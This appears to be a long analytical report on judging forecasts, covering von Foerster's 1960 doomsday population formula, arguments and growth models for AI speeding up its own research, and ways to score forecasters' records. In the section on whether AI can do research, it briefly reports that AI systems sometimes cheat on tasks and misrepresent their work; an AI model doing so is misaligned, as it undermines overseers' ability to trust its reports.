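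So the bend is evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster this year, but only weak evidence that AI as a whole has. OpenAI's strongest reason for caring about loss is that surprising abilities have appeared as it fell. But many other things improved over the same years, and nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. Until someone predicts a specific ability at a specific loss, almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm that lower loss brings new abilities.

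## A dated forecast that failed: world population and 13 November 2026

World population is a good subject for practising these checks because it has a clear unit and a published forecast extended its growth to a singularity whose date has now passed. In November 1960, the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that the number of people would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

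### From 24 estimates to a date

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Numbers then follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then have better technology and safer lives, and so grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population and estimated the exponent from historical data.

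The result is a case of the hyperbolic growth described earlier. If N is the population and τ is the number of years left before the blow-up, then

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, beginning at the time of Christ, by minimising the squared gaps between curve and data. They gave an error margin for each of the three fitted numbers:

- blow-up date: 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
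- constant: 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- power of τ: 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7 per cent. A power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01 (1 + 1/0.99), which means that doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper has 44.5 per cent, but its own equation gives 50.)

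The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to about 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The forecast's error margin runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

Even that margin is too narrow, because it assumes that the chosen curve is right and the population estimates are accurate. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the parameters, reports that a blow-up around 2100 with a power of 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye. This change lowers the growth exponent only from 2.01 to about 1.85 but moves the date by more than seventy years.

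As a test of their forecast, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured those errors against their own date of 2027, so the test could show at most that older and newer data fit the same curve. That agreement is no evidence that population would stay on the curve.

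### The formula and the head count

The table compares the formula with the World Bank's population series, which draws largely on United Nations estimates and is available as FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The third column gives a crude alternative to the formula by continuing the growth rate from 1950 to 1960, when world population rose from about 2.5 billion to 3.0 billion, or 1.9 per cent a year. All populations are mid-year figures in billions.

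| Year | Formula | Constant 1.9% growth from 1960 | Actual | Formula's growth over the next year | Actual growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.01 | 4.06 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.31 | 5.30 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.41 | 6.16 | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 28.63 | 9.35 | 7.85 | 18.4% | 0.8% |

The formula's estimate was 11 per cent too low in 1975 and 4 per cent too low in 1990. It passed the actual population between mid-1993 and mid-1994, was 14 per cent too high by 2000, and was 3.6 times the actual population in 2020.

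For three decades the world's population was larger than the formula predicted, which looked like confirmation. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, whose *Papers on World Population* lists the main articles in the debate, published one called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The prediction was closest to the real population in 1993, but only because the two curves crossed then. The formula was already badly wrong about growth. It gave a rate of 3.1 per cent a year, when the real rate was 1.5 per cent.

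The formula's decades of apparent success are also less impressive when compared with the crude rival, which was closer in every later year in the table. Part of the rival's advantage is that it starts from the correct population in 1960. But raising the formula's whole curve by 7 per cent, so that it starts there too, makes it less accurate by 2000, when it overshoots by 22 per cent.

The forecast can be judged before its error margin runs out in 2032. Even if the blow-up date moves to May 2032 and the other parameters stay the same, the formula gives about 27 billion people for mid-2025, when the actual population was 8.2 billion.

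### Why growth slowed

For most of history, more food meant more surviving children. In the mid-twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better harvests cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, so population growth sped up. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, but in the World Bank's figures the peak is nearer 2.1 per cent.

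Then people began having fewer children although they could afford more. Contraception became easier to get, women spent longer in education and paid work, and families moved to cities. The average number of births per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate, in a study summarised by the Russian news site APN, that world fertility probably dropped below the replacement level in 2026, the year in which the population was predicted to become infinite.

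So growth slowed because extra resources stopped leading to extra people, not because resources ran out. Von Foerster and colleagues did rather well on resources. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and joked that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death" but would be squeezed to death. Eight years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s, which didn't happen.

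### Objections at the time

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The three forecasters replied with a spirited defence of their mathematics and conclusions.

*Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) reports that one of the objections was that a pregnancy takes nine months. This is correct, but the limit it sets on growth is high. If half of all people were women who gave birth every nine months, and nobody died, the population would grow by 67 per cent a year. The formula doesn't exceed that rate until May 2025, so the objection rules out an infinite population but not the formula's figures for 1990 and 2000. A more realistic limit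 is about 5 per cent a year, even if nobody died, because few countries have ever recorded more than about 50 births a year per thousand people. The formula passes 5 per cent in early 2007.

Demographers also had a theory of why growth would slow, the demographic transition, in which societies move from high birth and death rates to low ones. Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*, traces it to work published between 1934 and 1945. The United Nations relied heavily on models of this transition for its 1957 projections, three years before the doomsday paper. Those projections, listed in the United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980*, were 4.22 billion people in 1980 and 6.28 billion in 2000. The actual figures were 4.44 and 6.16 billion. The formula gives 4.01 and 7.01 billion, so the demographers were closer both times.

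In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in *Science*. As Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports, he thinks the mathematics was sound and that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Hyperbolic growth did outperform the UN's 1951 and 1954 projections, which put the 1980 population at only 3.28 billion and 3.63 billion, but it did not outperform the 1957 projection, the most recent of the three when von Foerster and colleagues published.

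Birchenall's explanation of the failure is more convincing. He argues that the forecasters mistook the demographic conditions of their own time for permanent ones. To illustrate the mistake, he makes a joke forecast of his own, applying Japan's present population decline to the whole world and predicting that the last people will be gone on 5 May 3108.

### What an assessor could have seen in 1975

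In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science*. The world then had 12 per cent more people than the formula gave, so by the totals alone doomsday was on target or coming early.

The growth rate was more informative. Under the formula, it is nearly proportional to population, which rose by 28 per cent between 1963 and 1975. The growth rate should therefore have risen from 2.1 per cent a year to about 2.7 per cent, but it fell to 1.8 per cent.

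The choice of baseline matters, though. A famine in China pulled world population growth down to 1.4 per cent in 1960. Between that year and 1975, the growth rate and the population both rose by a third, almost exactly as the formula requires. Five-year averages are safer. Growth averaged 2.1 per cent in 1965–70 and 2.0 per cent in 1970–75, when the formula's rule called for about 2.3. The shortfall is real but modest, and it comes from today's figures, which are better than those available in 1975.

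But between 1968 and 1973 the United Nations lowered its projection for the year 2000 from 6.49 billion to 6.25 billion. And if cooperation and technology made populations grow faster, as the forecast proposed, the richest and best-connected countries should have been growing fastest. Their birth rates were among the lowest in the world, and in West Germany deaths had outnumbered births since 1972.

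An assessor in 1975 could have seen that growth had stopped accelerating and that the most developed countries were moving away from the hyperbola. They couldn't have known how soon poorer countries would follow, but they had enough evidence to prefer the UN's figure for 2000 to the formula's and to give the 2026 date almost no weight.

### Was it ever a forecast?

The 1960 forecast failed by any resolution criterion based on population figures. Its defenders can reply that it was only a conditional warning, because the paper's subtitle says population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (2026) calls that "if" decisive. Von Foerster and colleagues also wanted to prevent the outcome and called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half and hold families to just over two children. The birth rate has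 since fallen by slightly more than half without any such mechanism.

The paper only partly supports this reading. It also contains the sentence "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and a statement of "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from certain assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim that those assumptions will hold. The three authors used both words in the title of a 1962 article, but their original paper switches between projecting and forecasting.

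The phrase "as it has grown" in the conditional claim fits more than one curve. A hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2100 also roughly describes past population growth, so someone could accept the condition without accepting the 2026 date.

On a third reading, the hyperbola was a true account of the past whose mechanism then stopped working. The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea its best-known form in "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993). His model combines two assumptions:

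1. Technology limits population. Whenever people learn to produce more, their numbers rise until income per person is back at subsistence.
2. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention at once, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

Under the first assumption, population grows at the same percentage rate as technology. Under the second, that rate is proportional to population. Together they give dN/dt = gN², where g is a constant. The exponent of 2 is very close to the 2.01 that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting.

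Kremer also tested the idea on several populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. The order was as expected: Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. Five cases are few, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, but the test is independent of the world totals.

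In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth rises with income at first and then falls once people are rich enough, which produces the slowdown. The third reading therefore best explains why the curve fitted and why it failed. It deserves less credit as a prediction, because the slowdown was already obvious when Kremer wrote.

World population in the distant past may also not have followed a hyperbola closely. Estimates of ancient populations are partly guesswork, and Birchenall notes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

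### Could AI restore the feedback?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the same account to the economy in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled* (2019), which grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander attributes this to population. More wealth used to mean more food, more people and more inventors. He argues that machines replaced some of the missing workers but could not invent things.

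One reader objected that the graph depends on an arbitrary choice of year. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points. If the axis counts back from 2100 instead, those points bunch together and a straight line passes close to them, so the break in 1960 nearly disappears. The reader also complained that the graph leaves out periods when the economy shrank. Alexander answered the first objection with a version by Christiano that shows the same pattern using the size of the economy instead of dates, so it doesn't depend on a choice of year. This version doesn't address the missing periods.

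Finally, Alexander argues that if money can buy AI systems that do research, wealth will once again produce researchers, who produce more wealth. He thinks this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the systems are not much smarter than people, as long as the computing power available for research rises with wealth. He expects another bottleneck to appear eventually, but only after things have become very strange.

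The population case gives the argument some support. Copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, so the biological limits on the population loop would not apply. But that loop also depended on people choosing to have more children as they grew richer, and it broke when they stopped doing so. The AI loop similarly depends on companies and governments choosing to keep spending their gains on more research, and on having enough chips and electricity to do it. Kremer's second assumption may fail as well, because new ideas get harder to find. Whether AI research can grow fast enough to make up for that depends on r, the returns to research effort.

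## Testing the argument that AI will speed up its own development

The population loop broke at one link, when people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. The claim that AI will speed up its own development also depends on a chain of links. The philosopher David Chalmers set them out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a careful reworking of Good's argument. In his terms, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

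1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises hold, AI++ will follow. But Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument alone can't support a date in the 2030s. He also added "absent defeaters" to each premise, to cover disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. This qualification makes the argument hard to refute by waiting, because a century without AI++ might mean that a premise was false, or only that governments had banned the work.

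### What supports each premise

Chalmers argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to reproduce its workings in a computer. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. AI companies instead trained models on text, but few sceptics now focus on the premise that there will be AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem and, in some settings, at predicting which research ideas will work.

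The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent results. Having children isn't extendible, he pointed out, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Training on data with computing power has been extendible so far. Running many AI researchers at once would also help a lot, even if the models stopped improving at expert level. Chan and colleagues divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI can generate by the half a million that a model uses to do about a day of a researcher's work, which gives the labour of some 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

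Chalmers based the step from AI+ to AI++ on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 rounds the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, they never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those designers.

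Chalmers thought small differences in ability could have large effects on what people design. He compared an average person with Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer. This is a fair point about one step in which an AI designs a better AI, but it doesn't show that later steps will go as well.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues mainly against the proportionality thesis. His most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. The study by Bloom and colleagues mentioned earlier found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But chip companies had to hire those researchers, while an AI company could add more by copying software. The objection therefore succeeds only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the automated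 workforce can, and evidence from industries that relied on human researchers can't settle whether it does.

Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a linear rise in ratings. If that holds generally, each new generation of machines will need far more resources than the last. But this conclusion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. As Ord notes, chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player who gains 400 points multiplies their odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and nobody knows which, if either, is the proper measure of intelligence. Claims that progress in AI is exponential have the same problem. Testing the premise requires measuring how much faster research goes when better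 systems do it.

Thorstad is right that physical limits must end the chain from AI+ somewhere, but this refutes the premise only if the chain ends below AI++. Ord lists several ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the lack of training data in fields where people never write down what they know. Some of these could stop progress long before the laws of physics do. Nobody has a good estimate of how high any of these ceilings is.

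Thorstad also objects to the argument as a whole, because growth rarely keeps accelerating through several orders of magnitude. He wants unusually strong evidence before accepting that intelligence will do so. The population case supports him, since population growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating within a decade or so. The rarity of such growth is a good reason to start from a low probability, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast of two very fast years than to a forecast of growth towards infinity.

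Thorstad's remaining objection, that a few slow steps could hold up all the rest, needs a model of the research process.

### Turning the thesis into numbers

Economists who study growth have an equation that replaces the proportionality thesis with two numbers:

dA/dt = cE^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

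Under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c now includes the constant of proportionality. This is the hyperbolic equation used earlier for growth curves, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which is true exactly when r = λ/β is above 1.

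The notation is easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, which this report calls p. As this report defines them, r and p both show whether there is any acceleration, but they give different values for its strength. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2.

Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require acceleration. If every generation of machines brings the same percentage gain and takes the same time to build, r is 1 and growth is exponential, which would still reach AI++ eventually. Only the stronger claim that progress gets faster and faster requires an r above 1.

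Most of the current argument relies on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three fields of AI research and measured labour by the number of people who wrote papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 in one field, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The tenfold speed-up in about 17 months described earlier depends on these two numbers.

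### Infinity in 17 months, or never

With those averages, the simple model also goes to infinity in about 17 months. The table shows how other values change the result. Every row starts from the current pace of software progress, which Chan and colleagues estimate at one doubling every 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | p | Pace rises tenfold after | Model reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
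| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 15 months | 17 months |
| 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 29 months | 32 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | never | never |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 21 months | 23 months |

In this model, the pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level after nine-tenths of the time it takes to become infinite. Chan and colleagues put the tenfold speed-up at 17 months instead of 15 because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, even though progress is already speeding up during it. They put the infinite pace at 19 months. "About 17 months" can therefore refer to the tenfold speed-up in their calculation or to the infinite pace when the speed-up is counted from the start, so a reader who sees the figure quoted needs to check which is meant.

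The row with λ at 1 and β at 1.01 differs from the top row only in λ, which is 1.40 there. Growth theorists usually treat 1 as the upper limit for λ because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would be surprising. When λ drops to 1, r falls just below 1 and the model never reaches infinity, but growth hardly slows. After two years, software quality has risen about 38-fold, and its doubling time has lengthened from 4.5 months to 4.7. After the first 15 months, the gain is about 370-fold in the top row and tenfold in this one.

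But an analyst who changes λ should also change β, because researchers estimate the two together from the same history. If labour and software quality had both grown at constant rates, the equation could hold only if λ times the growth rate of labour equalled β times the growth rate of software quality. Such data would determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. Real data are less regular and contain a little more information, but an analyst who fixed λ at 1 would probably also get a lower β. The bottom row keeps the ratio at 1.39 and gives 23 months. The "never" row therefore shows how sensitive the model is and shouldn't be read as a rival estimate.

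The starting pace matters just as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Starting from this slower pace would roughly double all the times in the table.

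The estimates of r may be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years as the number of researchers, so the data may credit people with progress that depended on more chips. This could also help explain the strangely large λ. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would stay roughly constant, and r would be lower. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat greater capability as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues describe both kinds of error and don't claim to know which is larger. They also warn that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far from the rates in the table.

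### Chips, data, slow tasks and waiting

An AI company can copy its automated researchers but not its chips, and researchers need chips for their experiments. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it may be possible if researchers can learn what works from small experiments. AI companies probably have records that would help to show which is true.

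Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research offers similarly quick feedback, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Experiments in biology take much longer, so an explosion in AI research wouldn't necessarily spread to other fields immediately.

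Some steps also take time, however clever the designers are. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model after training, or make training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is strongest for tasks that machines can't do. Suppose a tenth of the work in a research project still needs people. Even if machines did the rest instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. If they did it 100 times faster, the project would go about nine times faster. That would still be extraordinary, but it would be a one-time gain rather than an explosion.

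The usual reply is that the remaining share keeps shrinking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, these two feedback loops produce a singularity within six years.

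That result depends on the large assumptions that machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, that gains in one sector reach the others, and that society spends part of its new wealth on more research. The automation is an input to the simulation, so the six-year figure can't be used to predict when that automation would happen. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is a useful answer to Thorstad because it shows that bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion in principle. But there are hardly any data on which tasks will resist automation, and a sceptic may doubt that automation will advance fast enough.

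To compare these models with the present, Cunningham and colleagues draw each one as a diagram of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of the loops that return to software quality add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. In the simple model with full automation, this total is p. The direct effect of better software on finding new ideas contributes 1 − β, or −0.01, and the automated researchers contribute λ, or 1.40, so p is 1.39.

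People still do much of the work of developing AI, which weakens the feedback loop in which AI labour speeds up that development. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports of how much faster they work with AI, the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. It has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Both numbers are rough. People's reports of their own productivity are unreliable, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.

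Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a singularity, since the elasticities can fall again when chips or data run short. A spurt of growth could then end after a year. AI systems could also keep getting better at improving AI benchmark scores while their value to the rest of the economy rises slowly.

### Why the time around the loop matters

A self-sustaining acceleration is not necessarily a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord gives the general rule. Let f(A) be the speed of progress at level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

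t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, the model has a singularity. This blow-up condition holds whenever f(A) is A^p with p above 1, but not for all growth faster than exponential. If f(A) is A log A, for example, growth is faster than any exponential, but the sum is infinite. A quantity that grows this way from 10 passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this equation when he debated the mathematics in 2003, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

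The formula A log A falls in a very narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The gap is much wider when the model accounts for improvement coming in rounds. Ord compares this to a microphone near a loudspeaker, where the howl grows in steps because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. In AI research, one round may take months. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite, however large the gains.

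A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Suppose the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by a vast number. If the times shrink slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, they add up to about 101 times the length of the first round. Capability can then become infinite in a finite time even if each round brings only a modest gain, provided the gains add up without limit.

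Training runs, building chip factories and experiments all take time, so the rounds are very unlikely to shrink like this. Ord thinks progress could plausibly start at the present pace and accelerate as machines take over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and later level off. If so, a hyperbola could fit the accelerating phase well and still give a wrong forecast of how it ends.

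This is a strong argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against an intelligence explosion. If automation only made research run ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that each improvement takes three months to reach the automated workforce, and leave their other central estimates unchanged. The singularity disappears, but in the long run the logarithm of software quality still doubles about every 6.4 months. A system a thousand times better than today's would become a million times better in about half a year, and a trillion times better half a year after that. These figures are not literal forecasts, since they leave out chips, data and any upper limit on improvement.

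### A range of dates, and late warnings

Li and colleagues also examine how precisely the simple model could predict a blow-up date if it were right. Their version drops the delay and replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as the software gets better. Whether the model explodes still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the model now gives a range of dates. The range is narrow if progress consists of many small improvements and wide if it consists of a few large ones, because one unusually short or long wait can then shift the date a lot.

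They then ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5 per cent risk of error. All times in the table are in months.

| Each improvement raises software quality by | 90% range for the blow-up | Average wait before detection | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
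| 900% | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs nine of them to detect the acceleration. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the model has less than two months to run. The test also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because the observer sees every improvement on the day it arrives and knows both the original pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be.

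Outsiders see much messier evidence. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. No one can say how many "improvements" that makes. But auditors inside a company could look at records that the theoretical model leaves out, such as how long each research project takes, and might notice an acceleration earlier. A bend in one published series, like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, is harder to interpret.

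The relative uncertainty does not shrink as the date approaches. If each improvement doubles software quality, the time left is on average about 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5 per cent chance that it is less than 2.1 times. A government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready, would have to start while doublings take at least 5.6 months. In the model, doublings take 4.5 months when full automation begins, so the government would have to start before then.

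All of these ranges assume that r is known, but it isn't. Li and colleagues take the interval of 0.73 to 2.09 from one of the three fields and fit a bell-shaped curve to the logarithm of r. This gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 give extremely long delays. Overall, the simple model has about a 63 per cent chance of reaching infinity within five years of full automation. Li and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and not a forecast. It leaves out every friction other than diminishing returns, so the real-world probability should be lower.

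### Can AI systems do the research?

All of these times are counted from full automation, so a forecaster also has to judge how close that is. Companies report using AI heavily. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a human worked. Neither figure measures discoveries, and the agents' working days can include time spent on approaches that fail.

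Results on research tasks are more informative. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept and note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. The accepted paper shows that an automated system can complete every stage of a small research project, but not how often the results are useful.

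Full automation also requires machines to do the parts of AI research they are worst at. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make real work more productive. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which is a more worrying problem for anyone who expects full automation soon. If people have to check every claim, checking becomes one of the slow tasks that limit the whole process.

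Cunningham and colleagues say that people might remain a bottleneck, and one reason they mention is that AI lacks taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. But Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which next step in a project is worth taking. Better choices could also partly offset the shortage of chips, because a company that chooses its experiments better can learn more from the same hardware.

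Picking the next experiment on a task with a clear measure of success is a different skill from thinking of a new method, so a system could be superhuman at the first and poor at the second. Bottlenecks matter most when abilities are this uneven. But AI systems are improving rapidly at AI research, so a weakness that researchers find this year may not last long, especially if companies can train systems to overcome it.

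None of this evidence measures λ or β. An AI company could estimate λ fairly directly by giving the same problem and the same chips to two teams of agents, one twice as large as the other, and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that companies could publish without revealing much: how fast their algorithms are getting more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

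## Scoring a forecaster's past predictions

Kurzweil's supporters often defend his dates by pointing to his record. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, gives his accuracy as 86 per cent in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), and treats his correct predictions about technologies such as chess computers and smartphones as a reason to trust his date of 2029 for human-level AI. Kurzweil cites the same figure when people doubt that date, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*.

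A track record is attractive evidence because anyone can check it without understanding chips or growth models. Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86 per cent accurate, while other reviewers, who didn't always assess the same predictions, put his accuracy between 7 and 42 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how they counted.

### A procedure

A fair assessment has six steps:

1. Collect every prediction from a given book or period before looking up any outcomes.
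2. Split each passage into single statements that can be true or false separately.
3. Fix the deadline, the country, and the meaning of vague words such as "common".
4. Give the statements in random order to several raters who can't see each other's answers and, if possible, don't know who made the predictions.
5. Let the raters answer "cannot decide", and report how often they do.
6. Score a simple rival on the same statements, for instance someone who expected nothing to change.

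The first step matters because people remember striking successes and failures. Kurzweil has complained, with some justification, that a critic listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones but left out well over a hundred others.

Raters may also be too generous. An assessor can test this by giving half of them the original statement ("most portable computers do not have keyboards") and the other half its opposite. If 60 per cent of the first half and 55 per cent of the second call their version true, the raters are agreeing with whatever they read.

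### Calibration and the Brier score

A count of hits treats a confident mistake like a hesitant one. If a forecaster gives probabilities, an assessor can do better. One check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster rates at 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should occur. Another is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

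B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

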